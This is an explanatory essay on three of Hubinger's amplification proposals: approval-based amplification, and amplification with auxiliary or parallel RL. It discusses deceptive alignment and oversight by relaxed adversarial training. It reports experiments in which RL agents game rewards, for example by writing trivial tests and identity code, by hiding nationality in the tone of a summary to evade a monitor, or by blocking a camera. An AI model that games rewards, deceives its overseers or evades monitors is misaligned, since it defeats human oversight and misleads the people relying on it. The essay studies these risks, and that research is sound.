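# Adding approval or reinforcement learning to imitative amplification: three of Hubinger's eleven proposals

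## Imitative amplification and the case for changing its training signal

Imitative amplification is a proposed method for training an advanced AI system to answer questions. A model learns to imitate a human who may consult that same model before answering, so the answers it learns from improve as the model does. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) compares eleven ways of building such systems safely with machine learning. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Several of the proposals start from imitative amplification, and three of those change what drives the training. One scores the model by the human's approval instead of by imitation. The other two add reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical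 reward.

### A human with a model's help

Imitative amplification is meant for tasks that lack a good training signal. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where a signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car drives well. Neither can evaluate a transit system design or an economic policy, except perhaps by waiting years for the results. If developers instead train on a convenient proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which the human gets help from copies of the model being trained. Imitative amplification is the simplest version of this method.

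Imitative amplification trains a model, M, to imitate Amp(M), which is a human, H, answering questions with M's help. The imitation loss penalizes the difference between M's and Amp(M)'s answers to the same question. Training lowers that loss, rebuilds Amp(M) with the improved M, and repeats. H need not be a live person every time, since a model of H's decisions can replace H for most of the work.

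An example in the 2018 paper shows how this unrolls. H must identify the largest risks of carrying out a hundred-page design but has time to read only a few pages of it.

At the start M answers at random, so H gets no useful help from it and has to rely on what a person can learn from a few pages. The first trained version, M₁, therefore imitates H working alone, and it can answer a question about one paragraph well but does poorly on the whole design. In the second round H splits the big question into, say, five smaller ones that an unaided person could answer. M₁ answers those five as H would, and H combines the answers. M₂ learns to imitate one human who has consulted five others. In the third round the five subquestions go to M₂, which answers each as well as a human with five helpers would. M₃ therefore imitates 31 people in three layers (1 + 5 + 25). After ten rounds, M would be imitating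 a tree of about 2.4 million people, if it imitated perfectly each time.

If training continues until M stops changing, M's answers equal Amp(M)'s. Christiano named this end point HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", meaning a human who can consult humans who can consult humans, without limit. Hubinger notes that training would reach HCH exactly only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. H must also eventually answer some questions without consulting anyone. If H passed every question down unchanged, nobody would do any work, and M's answers would equal Amp(M)'s whatever they were.

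The finished M contains no such tree. Christiano and colleagues split questions only to generate training data, and the model may find different shortcuts to the same answers. Their experiments covered five toy problems, among them finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in H's place. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the loop can be stable even though its target keeps changing. The paper says explicitly that these experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real problems.

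### Four tests, and a loss with a known optimum

Hubinger puts every proposal through four tests. Outer alignment is whether a model that performed optimally on the training objective would be trying to do what we want. Inner alignment is whether the training process produces a model that pursues that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger wrote with four co-authors, introduced this second concern in its discussion of trained models that are themselves optimising for something. The most troubling case it describes is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a different goal of its own and understands the training objective well enough to score highly on it, but does so only to pursue its own goal later.

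The remaining two tests are about usefulness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger includes both because doing nothing would pass any safety test but wouldn't reduce the danger from everyone else's systems.

The outer alignment of imitative amplification depends on whether HCH, a vast tree of carefully instructed humans, would be trustworthy, and its performance competitiveness depends on whether HCH would be capable enough. If some hard problems can be solved only by an insight that no one can break into smaller questions, HCH will fail on them, and so will a perfect imitation of it.

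Hubinger had stated the first test more precisely in January 2020. A loss function is "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss on it is at least trying to do what we want. This definition allows for honest mistakes, which HCH would certainly make.

No real model will reach the optimum, but Hubinger cared what lies there because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A loss may track human wishes well enough at today's level of ability but stop doing so when a stronger model optimizes it harder. If we know that the optimum itself is fine, optimizing harder at least moves the model toward something acceptable. Things can still go wrong on the way, for instance through deceptive alignment, as Hubinger said. But he counted it a real advantage of imitative amplification that its optimum is a structure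 made only of people, whom one can instruct and reason about.

How much this helps depends on HCH, and the case for trusting HCH is informal. Like a society, HCH is made only of people, and societies regularly do things that no sensible member would have chosen. Calling HCH aligned also means little without specifying how capable it has to be, because anyone can make it safe by telling its humans to answer only arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted this point in discussion and restated his view as the claim that real people with careful instructions are more likely to form an uncompetitive HCH than an unaligned one.

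Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, objected to testing whether a loss is "outer aligned at optimum". Shah argued that optimal behaviour on a real loss can be very strange in ways that may not matter. For almost any loss that a physical computer calculates, the best policy is arguably to tamper with the computer so that the loss always reads zero, so almost every loss would fail the test, including imitation. The objection seems right if the test is used as a pass mark. It weakens the comparison Hubinger mainly wanted less, which was between a loss whose intended optimum people can describe and a loss whose optimum nobody can describe.

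### Relaxed adversarial training

A good optimum is of little use if training produces a model with some other goal. The versions of amplification discussed here use relaxed adversarial training to guard against this. Hubinger developed the method from an idea of Christiano's in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary hunts for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developers penalise the model for them. A deceptive model could escape by waiting for an input that no adversary can construct. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knows. A model that behaved well until it saw those factors would pass every test, and one day someone might publish them. The "relaxed" method therefore has the adversary describe a situation without having to produce it:

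1. The developers ask Amp(M), in the role of adversary, for a kind of situation in which M would be especially likely to behave unacceptably. The answer is a description, α, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048".
2. Amp(M), now in the role of overseer, estimates how likely such a situation is to arise once M is in use.
3. The overseer estimates how likely M is to behave unacceptably if it does arise.
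4. The developers multiply the two estimates and use the product as a penalty, which training lowers together with the imitation loss.

In symbols:

penalty(M) = P(α arises in use) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given α)

Suppose a situation has a 1% chance of arising, and M has a 30% chance of misbehaving in it. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.003. If another situation has a 0.001% chance of arising and M has a 90% chance of misbehaving in it, the penalty is only 0.000009, so the adversary does better to report the first. If the estimates are accurate, the penalty can't exceed M's total probability of misbehaving. It equals that total when the adversary's description covers every case in which M would misbehave, so a good adversary brings the penalty close to the total.

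"Unacceptably" has a narrow meaning here. Christiano wanted a standard with two properties. A model that always met it and did well on average would be good enough, and requiring the model to meet it would not make a hard task much harder. A model can make an honest error or fail to do anything interesting and still meet this standard.

Hubinger's 2020 paper reduces all this to a single oversight signal, the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour, which serves as a loss throughout training. If M were only inspected at intervals, it could turn deceptive between two inspections and already be hiding the fact by the second. Applying the signal continuously is meant to ensure that each small adjustment pushes M away from becoming deceptive. The risk is overfitting, where training finds an M with obscure internals that satisfies the overseer without being safe.

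*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* divides the remaining work into two problems. One is the recursion problem. The overseer is partly made of M, so if M behaves unacceptably, Amp(M) may do the same. Hubinger suggests keeping real humans in the loop, especially early on, and building the overseer from an older version of M that the developers already trust. The overseer could then search back through the later versions to find where the trouble began, and have the developers retrain from just before that point. The protection has to hold only for models that training might pass through.

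The oversight problem remains even when Amp(M) is sound. The overseer's low estimates of risk must be correct. For any dangerous M, the adversary must be able to find a description that would persuade the overseer of the danger. There must also be a good M that is not too hard to find and that the overseer can confidently recognise as good. Hubinger thinks this last condition is the most critical. An overseer that starts out doubtful will stay doubtful about an opaque model. That doubt is appropriate if the model is bad, but it also keeps the overseer from recognising a good one. Meeting this condition requires much better tools for seeing inside models than existed in 2019.

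To make the overseer's job easier, Hubinger proposes that it check for myopia, which is a simpler property than honesty. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard for that output, such as its closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the output's later effects. A deceptive model behaves well now so that it can act differently later, which a truly myopic model has no reason to do. Because a model has to stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, an overseer watching for the loss of myopia might catch the change before the model starts hiding anything. Myopia might also make M more useful, because a far-sighted M could give simple, unhelpful answers to make the human easier to predict, and so easier to imitate.

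All of this is a hope. When Hubinger was asked in 2020 what verifying myopia would involve, he guessed that it would be easier than verifying the absence of deception. He said nobody yet knew whether an algorithm could do it or whether it would require human judgement.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In December 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* raised a difficulty for imitative amplification and every scheme like it. "Prosaic" alignment is the attempt to make human-level AI safe by adapting today's machine learning methods, on the assumption that those methods may be enough to build it without any new theory of intelligence.

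Kokotajlo conjectures that the most capable systems will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives in the best environments or on the best data, and that a project that gives up any one of these will fall well behind. But a safety scheme comes with its own data and its own objective, such as imitating a human or winning debates before a human judge. That leaves its developers two plans.

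Developers can train a system from scratch on the scheme's objective, but by the conjecture it will not be competitive. Or they can first train a cutting-edge system in whatever way works best, and then retrain it for the scheme. Kokotajlo imagines an agent trained in a large collection of video games until it is roughly as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 80, and then retrained to debate. Before the retraining starts, the agent may well have goals quite different from its makers' and enough understanding to pretend to cooperate. The retraining would have to replace those goals, but it could easily teach the agent to hide them instead. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive schemes would have to create misaligned optimisers on purpose and then try to repair them.

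The argument is only as strong as the conjecture, which Hubinger addressed in his reply. He said amplification is a bet that language modelling alone is enough. Language may contain enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking one wants. What it cannot teach, such as fine physical control, may not matter much if the first advanced system's main job is to help design the second. On this view, the scheme's own data are already cutting-edge, and training from scratch has little downside.

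Christiano doubted that a model trained only to predict naturally occurring data or human demonstrations would be competitive, and he saw no need for the bet if developers could train an agent and a question-answerer together from the start. Hubinger thought that better-chosen training examples might make a full RL objective unnecessary, and he returned to the safety benefit of knowing the loss's optimum. Kokotajlo later softened the claim. If predicting text reliably produces systems that are not agents, most of the danger in the second plan disappears and the dilemma hardly arises.

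If Christiano's doubt is right, a stronger training signal should replace or supplement imitation, preferably one that acts while the overseer is already watching. Hubinger's paper makes three such proposals, all of which use relaxed adversarial training. Proposal 4, approval-based amplification, replaces the imitation loss with an approval signal, the score that Amp(M) gives to each of M's answers. Proposal 10, amplification with an auxiliary RL objective, keeps the imitation loss and also trains M on a reward from some environment or game. Proposal 11, amplification alongside RL, also keeps the imitation loss but trains a separate RL agent, π, alongside M.

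## Replacing imitation with approval

In approval-based amplification, proposal 4, Amp(M) no longer writes an answer for M to copy. M writes the answer and Amp(M) scores it. Relaxed adversarial training stays in place, so M has to raise the approval signal and also lower the oversight signal. One can write the combined objective as

score(M) = average approval of M's answers − λ × oversight signal

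where λ sets how much approval the developers would give up for a lower estimated risk. As Hubinger points out, the two parts need not stay separate. An estimate of danger is itself a kind of disapproval, so Amp(M) can weigh both and return a single number.

A score doesn't show M what a better answer would have been, so M has to find one by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), by William Saunders, posting as William_S, describes a typical update. M samples an answer, Amp(M) rates it, and the training algorithm makes that answer more likely in proportion to the rating. Rohin Shah asked why anyone would need RL for this, since RL usually deals with rewards spread over time and here there is only one. Christiano replied that M still has to produce its answer word by word. In Shah's restatement, the step that ends the answer earns Amp(M)'s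 rating of the whole answer and every other step earns zero, so nothing that happens afterward affects M's reward.

### What approval training converges to

In the earlier example, H must identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design. In the first round M is untrained, so H judges alone, and M₁ learns to list the risks that an unaided H rates most highly. In the second round H can ask M₁ whether a listed risk is real. M₁ gives the reply that an unaided H would find most satisfying, and M₂ learns to produce the list that H scores highest after hearing such replies. In the third round M₂ advises H, and M₃ learns to maximise H's approval given that advice. If M₁ learned to make H believe something false, that belief affects how H scores M₂, and M₂'s resulting advice affects how H scores M₃.

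In the limit, this produces a tree in which humans alternate with approval-maximising models, whereas HCH contains only humans. Approval training does not converge to the answer HCH would approve of most, because the models advising the judge are also maximising approval. Trusting the approval tree requires predicting the behaviour of many arbitrary models, each maximising the approval of a different part of the tree. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee outer alignment for such a tree.

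In January 2020 he mentioned a hybrid that avoids part of this. Developers could first train a model to approximate HCH by imitation, then train a second model to maximise the first one's approval. The model acting as judge would then approximate a tree made up only of people, although the second model could still learn to fool it.

### The case for scoring answers

People often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. If that holds for the questions M will face, approval lets M learn from ideas and arguments that no human would have come up with but that a human can recognise as good. M's advice would then make every H in the tree more capable, and the finished system might outperform HCH. Hubinger also thinks approval may train M more efficiently, though he is less sure of this. But a powerful language model could measure the distance between two answers in considerable detail,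 and the training algorithm can calculate directly how to adjust M to reduce that distance, whereas with a human's score it has to estimate the right adjustment from samples.

A commenter on Hubinger's overview objected that a score, which is one number or just a yes or no, is a poorer signal than a demonstration, which contains a complete answer. Hubinger replied that evaluation is richer than imitation in many cases, and pointed to the comparison between RL and plain copying of an expert's behaviour. The commenter suspected that they meant different things by "richer", which seems right. One demonstration does hold more information than one score, but that information is about what Amp(M) would do. A score measures how good M's own attempt was, even if Amp(M) would never have made that attempt.

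Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example of why the difference can matter. A human trains a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks over the pile at the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the human does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because this maximises the chance that it does the same thing as the human and makes the two hardest to tell apart. The human wants the robot to stack the blocks successfully, even if slowly, but never demonstrates slow, successful stacking.

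The robot stands for M. Each round of amplification makes Amp(M) more capable, and at some point it will exceed what a model of M's size can reproduce. M must then approximate, and "as close as possible to Amp(M)'s answer" may be a bad rule for choosing the approximation. Readers wondered whether a better measure of distance would solve the problem. It might for blocks, but nobody has an obviously good measure for written answers, and M could fall short for many reasons besides size, such as too little data. Another suggestion was that Amp(M) could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and back off whenever M stopped learning, which might work but would have to be designed.

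Christiano's response was to fall back on maximisation, for instance by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this the only response "we really understand at the moment", but said he would like to avoid the problems with maximisation.

### Gaming the approver

The chief problem is that M earns approval for answers that seem good to Amp(M), and some of these will be convincing but wrong. According to Hubinger, developers will notice the system's poor performance if a bad idea fails as soon as someone tests it. But if the idea takes years to fail, approval-based amplification will look more capable than it is, and developers may therefore prefer it to imitation.

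Wei Dai, another participant in the 2019 discussion, argued that if Amp(M) rates some bad answer very highly and training runs long enough, M will eventually produce that answer, receive the high rating and become more likely to produce it again. Saunders agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem. He hoped that Amp(M) might examine each new candidate more carefully as the number of candidates grows, or might reject many plausible answers in order to accept no bad ones, but he conceded that somebody would still have to show that either works. Christiano suggested penalising M for drifting too far from an attempted imitation of Amp(M). He argued more broadly that a competitive system must be able to search for highly rated actions anyway, so its developers have to fix the judge's weaknesses whichever signal they train on.

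One proposed repair would restore HCH as the limit. The human first writes an answer, then sees M's answer and rates how close the two are. If M maximises closeness, it is imitating again. Hubinger was pretty sceptical of this. The human still sees M's answer before rating it, and a clever answer could change how the human thinks about the question or about what counts as close. The repair also loses much of the benefit of approval, since the human has to produce an answer as well as judge one. It does keep one advantage over an automatic distance metric, because a person comparing two attempts at stacking blocks would probably rate slow success above failure.

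In 2019, Saunders questioned whether imitation belongs in a safer class. He argued that the imitated human may do anything, including asking Amp(M) to rate every possible answer and then giving the one with the highest rating. A model that copies this human perfectly gives the same answer as a model trained on approval. Saunders concluded that the two methods converge given perfect training and unlimited computation.

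Shah and Wei Dai replied that this wasn't imitation learning as they understood it. If Amp(M) searches only a little, perhaps because its human is being careful, M should learn to give the answer that this small search produces. In Shah's version, Amp(M) answers many questions and M trains on those answers. Saunders responded that imitation permits the exhaustive search by default. Developers could instruct the human to avoid it, but they would have to do this without severely limiting what the system can do, and they would first need to know what kind of limited search is safe.

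The argument resumed in 2020, when Hubinger maintained that careful instructions could rule out the dangerous searches, though this might reduce competitiveness. Saunders accepted that imitation seems safer, at least for problems that people can solve by splitting them up without any search, and he wanted to use it wherever possible, but he doubted that such problems are enough. For example, he didn't know how to find better ways to split up problems than humans use, except by searching for whatever earns the most approval. He noted that developers can restrict approval too, such as by automatically discarding any answer outside a class they have defined as safe.

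Hubinger's distinction still holds, but in a weaker form. A human who searches inside an imitated tree can decide whether a question calls for a search and how many candidates to try. Approval training searches on every question, within limits the developers set in advance. If most hard problems need a wide search, having this choice won't add much safety.

### Single-step reward and the incentive to deceive

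One advantage of approval for inner alignment is that maximising it is compatible with the myopia that Hubinger wants the overseer to check for, because Amp(M) scores each answer once.

But even a myopic M can fool H within a single answer. Hubinger worries that an M with this incentive will be more prone to deception and to hiding facts from H during oversight. If the overseer inspects M's internals, M may also learn to obscure them. That would make M less safe. It would also make training slower or more expensive, because Amp(M) would find it harder to become confident in any version of M. Combining approval and oversight into one score may make this worse, since any trick that improves the score would then defeat both.

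Imitative amplification has part of the same risk because it can also overfit the oversight signal. Researchers have since found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to hide the signs of a behaviour from the monitor without stopping the behaviour.

Hubinger also sees a possible benefit. Approval trains M to give help that humans find useful, and the overseer relies on that help. Amp(M) may therefore become a better overseer than its counterpart in imitative amplification if M's advice is honest, though it would become a worse one if M has learned to flatter.

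### Experiments with myopic approval

Google DeepMind has tested a close relative of the approval signal. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents by "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL adjusts each action according to all the reward that follows it. MONA uses only

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The agent therefore learns foresight only from the overseer's judgement. The aim is to prevent cheating that takes several steps, in which an early action sets up a later one to collect undeserved reward. There is no amplification in these experiments, since the overseer never consults the agent in training.

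In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, an agent trained with ordinary RL had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received the same rewards at each step but sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

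The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary RL agents scored higher by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, which was more doubtful for English applicants than for Welsh ones with the same finances. A monitor for mentions of nationality barely detected this. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect their decisions.

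The penalty seems to have had little to do with why the agent hid mentions of nationality, so this is weak evidence of a model learning to evade its monitor. In one run the team accidentally rewarded these mentions, and the agent still hid them. The team suspects that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

How the overseer forms its opinion strongly affects whether the agent cheats. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer let a frozen model finish the task and based its approval on the result. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, and the cheating returned. Approval must therefore depend on whether an action looks good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues also warn about overseers who delegate their predictions to something more capable, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly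 forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the cheat without understanding it. The overseer Amp(M) also relies on a capable adviser, and under proposal 4 that adviser has itself learned to seek approval.

*MONA* also contains a result that supports the capability case for approval. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the future reward that an expert would go on to collect after the action. An agent that maximises r_MONA perfectly then does at least as well as the expert from every starting point:

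V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s)

A perfect imitator only equals the expert. The agent can do better because at each step it picks the action with the best prospects, which may differ from the expert's choice. But the proof assumes accurate approval, and an overseer can't accurately value what it doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought it was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think that learning that move with MONA would have been difficult, if not impossible.

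The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final rates from DeepMind's released data, then replaced the perfect approver with one that learned from examples. The table shows the best run with the learned approver.

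| Training | Cheated | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approver | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the settings Heath tried had only one run each. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat. Longer training might have taught it to do the task or to block the camera, and proposal 4 depends on which of these behaviors an imperfect approver produces.

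None of these experiments used human approval, so they can't show how easily M would learn to fool H. MONA doesn't claim to prevent that. Its incentive theorem implies that the agent has no reason to influence later states or rewards, but the agent still has a reason to influence its current approval. In the programming task, it could cheat in a single step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected output.

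Farquhar and colleagues cite evidence that such gaming works on people, including the tendency of chatbots trained on human ratings to tell users what they want to hear and a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training on such ratings. In 2025 Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulation of an answer's consequences before they score it. This might expose advice that sounds good and turns out badly, but it also ties approval to outcomes, which brought the cheating back in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of outcomes and strengthen the overseer by other means.

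## Training one model on imitation and reward together

In proposal 10, amplification with an auxiliary RL objective, Amp(M) acts in some environment, such as a game or a simulation, and M receives the reward that Amp(M) earns there. This reward joins the imitation loss and the oversight signal in a single loss:

loss(M) = w × distance − (1 − w) × reward + λ × oversight signal

Distance here is the imitation loss, and the reward has a minus sign because training lowers the loss. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitation counts relative to reward, and λ again weights the oversight signal.

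Hubinger treats M's answers to H's questions as its actions, so M affects the environment only through H. If H is playing chess, M gains nothing by finding a winning move that H ignores or misunderstands. M therefore has to learn how to advise a human as well as how to analyse a position. M would gain by telling H something false if that led H to the right move.

### Annealing and the distance cap

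The environment can be a debate. In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model compete to convince a human judge of different answers. Suppose Amp(M) is debating which risk in the hundred-page design is the largest, and the reward is the judge's score. M can offer H any of three answers. Answer A is exactly what Amp(M) would have said. Answer B is a better argument that Amp(M) would not have thought of. Answer C is persuasive but wrong. The numbers below are invented, with the oversight signal left out and Amp(M) held fixed.

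| Answer | Distance | Reward | Has the lowest weighted loss if | Earns the most under a distance cap of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | w is above 1/2 | less than 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | w is between 1/3 and 1/2 | 0.3 up to 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | w is below 1/3 | 0.5 or more |

At w = 0.4, for example, the losses are −0.36 for A, 0.12 − 0.54 = −0.42 for B and 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 for C, so training favours B.

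Annealing means changing w during training until one part of the loss has no influence. If w rises to 1, the reward no longer affects training and M ends at A, which is HCH in the limit. If w falls to 0, M ends at C, or more generally at whatever behaviour gets the most reward in the environment. Hubinger expects developers will usually want to anneal towards imitation, because HCH is much easier to understand than the best possible behaviour in a complicated environment.

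The starting value of w matters too. If w rises from 0.2 to 1, training favours C first, then B, then A, so M first learns to persuade people of something false. Starting at 0.4 would avoid this, but developers won't know the thresholds in advance, because they depend on answers M hasn't found yet. The oversight signal may not exclude C either, since a wrong answer about a design usually isn't catastrophic.

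Hubinger's other option is to use imitation as a constraint, so that M maximises reward while staying within a fixed distance of HCH. This cap rules out more distant answers however high their reward, whereas with a weighted loss a large enough reward can make up for any distance. In the example, a cap of 0.4 gives the developers B, the answer they would want.

According to Hubinger, whether the constraint keeps M safe depends on how developers measure distance and on whether HCH stays safe under small deviations. "The cooling system is safe" and "the cooling system is not safe" differ by one word, so a crude measure would put them close together. Developers also can't compute HCH, so they have to measure the distance to Amp(M) instead. Amp(M) consults M, and if every M in the tree may deviate a little, the deviations could add up to something far from HCH. The constraint might also make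 M better at working with people, or it might prevent M from doing well at the task at all.

### Whether the gain survives annealing

Adding a reward could make training more efficient because it gives M information that imitation lacks, though running the environment takes resources. The reward also lets M learn long tasks in which the benefit of an early choice comes much later, and imitation alone might not teach these. Imitation helps in turn by providing feedback after every answer, whereas pure RL may give no reward until the end of a long game.

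If developers gradually reduce the reward to zero, the limit of training is HCH, so the finished system can do no more than a perfect imitative amplifier could. M might still approach that limit sooner than it would through imitation alone. According to Hubinger, this requires that HCH be able to produce the behaviour the reward teaches, and that doing well at the RL task correlate with imitating HCH well.

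Whether HCH can produce the behaviour depends on the task. M might help H win a video game through fast judgements that nobody could reconstruct by dividing the problem into questions. HCH couldn't make those judgements, so once only the imitation loss remains, training would no longer favour them. The requirement is easier to meet for planning or research, if people can break such work into parts.

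Even when HCH could do the task, practising it may not bring M closer to HCH's answers. For example, a tree of humans might play chess well by slow analysis, and M could learn from the reward to suggest equally good moves without getting better at giving the tree's explanations. Hubinger therefore suggests tasks that resemble the imitation itself, such as predicting text or winning a human's approval in a debate. Debate looks like a good choice if true answers tend to win. But if C beats B in front of the judge, the reward moves M away from HCH, and imitation later has to reverse that change. The argument for a lasting gain is therefore reasonable for some tasks, but for debate it depends on true answers tending to win, which is the same assumption that makes debate safe.

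### Combining amplification with debate

Hubinger had described a version of proposal 10 in February 2020, in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. Its debaters are two copies of Amp(M), and training runs as follows:

1. Amp(M) gives an argument on some question, including the answer it favours. A record keeps the argument and a trace of how Amp(M) produced it, so that later debaters can inspect the trace with transparency tools.
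2. Amp(M) decides whether the argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the other side argues next.
3. When the debate stops, Amp(M) judges whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
4. M trains on this verdict as a reward, on the distance between its own answers and Amp(M)'s, and on a penalty for the risk of catastrophe.

Developers could weight the reward against the imitation loss, apply a constraint, or count the imitation loss as part of the reward. They could also adjust the balance between imitation and debate through the length of the debates. If Amp(M) always accepts the first argument, the procedure reduces to imitative amplification, and the longer the debates run, the closer it comes to pure debate. Hubinger liked this because the procedure would use debate mainly when amplification wasn't giving good answers. One reader pointed out that with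 a weak M the debate might never end. The reader also doubted that M would learn to argue both sides, since it might learn to give whichever answer convinces the judge, regardless of whose turn it is.

Shah asked why Hubinger wanted an RL objective and offered two possible reasons. Some tasks, such as Atari games, suit RL, and practising them might quickly teach M useful ways of representing the world. Alternatively, M may be unable to imitate perfectly, and the imitation loss can then reward the wrong kind of error, as it does for the block-stacking robot in *Against mimicry*. Hubinger answered that he was thinking of the second reason.

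That answer fits badly with annealing towards imitation. A reward for stacking the blocks would help the robot only while the reward has some weight in the loss. Once w reaches 1, failing again gives the lower loss. A tight distance cap has the same problem, because slow success is far from anything the human does. Learning useful representations is a better reason for a temporary reward, since M might keep them after the reward is gone. To correct bad imitation, developers would have to keep some reward until the end of training or find a better measure of distance.

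Shah also objected that having a human in the middle changes the game. The case for debate rests on how two ideal players would play a zero-sum game, but here M advises a human player. Suppose M advises H at rock-paper-scissors, and H dislikes paper so much that, when told to play it, H plays rock 33% of the time. The safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time. To get H to do this, M should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. H then plays paper two thirds of the times M recommends it and rock the other third, so H plays each move 33% of the time overall.

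M's best advice therefore differs from what Amp(M) does, which is what the imitation loss trains M to copy. If M started by recommending rock, paper and scissors equally often and kept copying H's play, H would replace a third of the remaining paper with rock in every round. M would end up recommending rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third and paper never. An opponent who always played paper would then win two games in three.

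As a solution, Shah suggested that developers might trust a human with amplification only if Amp(M) is more capable than M, so that H improves M's advice rather than spoiling it. Hubinger said he basically thought about it this way. He mostly wanted the process to end in amplification, so a distorted debate didn't worry him much. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly identical in most cases, which would restore the ordinary debate game for anyone who annealed towards debate. This last point is weak, because annealing towards debate removes the loss that makes M and Amp(M) alike. Ending in amplification doesn't remove the difficulty either, because if H has a consistent bias that M can't correct, each round of imitation may entrench it further.

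### Clear advice and persuasive advice

For inner alignment, the main attraction of proposal 10 is that M gets reward only if H can use its answers. M therefore has to learn to present its knowledge clearly, and Hubinger hopes this will also make M easier to oversee. The benefit would be largest if doing well in the environment required the same skills as overseeing a model.

But M is also learning to change what a human does, and tricking the human may be an effective way to do that. The risk resembles the gaming of approval in proposal 4, except that an outcome can expose some errors a rater would miss. In chess, for example, a position doesn't improve just because H believes it has. A debate offers much less protection because the reward is a human's opinion.

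The reward also makes myopia harder to check. An early argument in a debate may earn its reward only at the final verdict, so M benefits from planning ahead. M could still be myopic about whole debates, optimising only for the current one. Hubinger considers this possibility for other proposals in his overview, and suspects it would be less natural for a model and significantly harder to verify than myopia about single answers.

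Debate adds a complication because one debater may have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. Google DeepMind's alignment team accepts this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which studies debate as a way to train models with feedback from other AI systems. One debater, Alice, proposes a solution, and another, Bob, attacks it as strongly as possible whether or not it is correct. The team allows Bob to lie because it cares only about the alignment and correctness of Alice's first turn. In Hubinger's procedure, however, the same M helps both debaters, the judge and the overseer, so a habit of arguing for false conclusions could spread from one role to the others.

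Annealing the reward away doesn't necessarily remove what M learned from it. An M that became deceptive while the reward was in use could then imitate Amp(M) faithfully while waiting for a chance to defect. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes the claim that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity, and rejects the deceptive-alignment argument among others. If the paper is right, imitative amplification looks safer, but the conclusion wouldn't automatically cover proposal 10, because its M is trained partly on a reward.

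### Experiments with advisers and critics

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains one model on all three parts of this loss. Several teams have tested something like the reward part, with another model in H's place.

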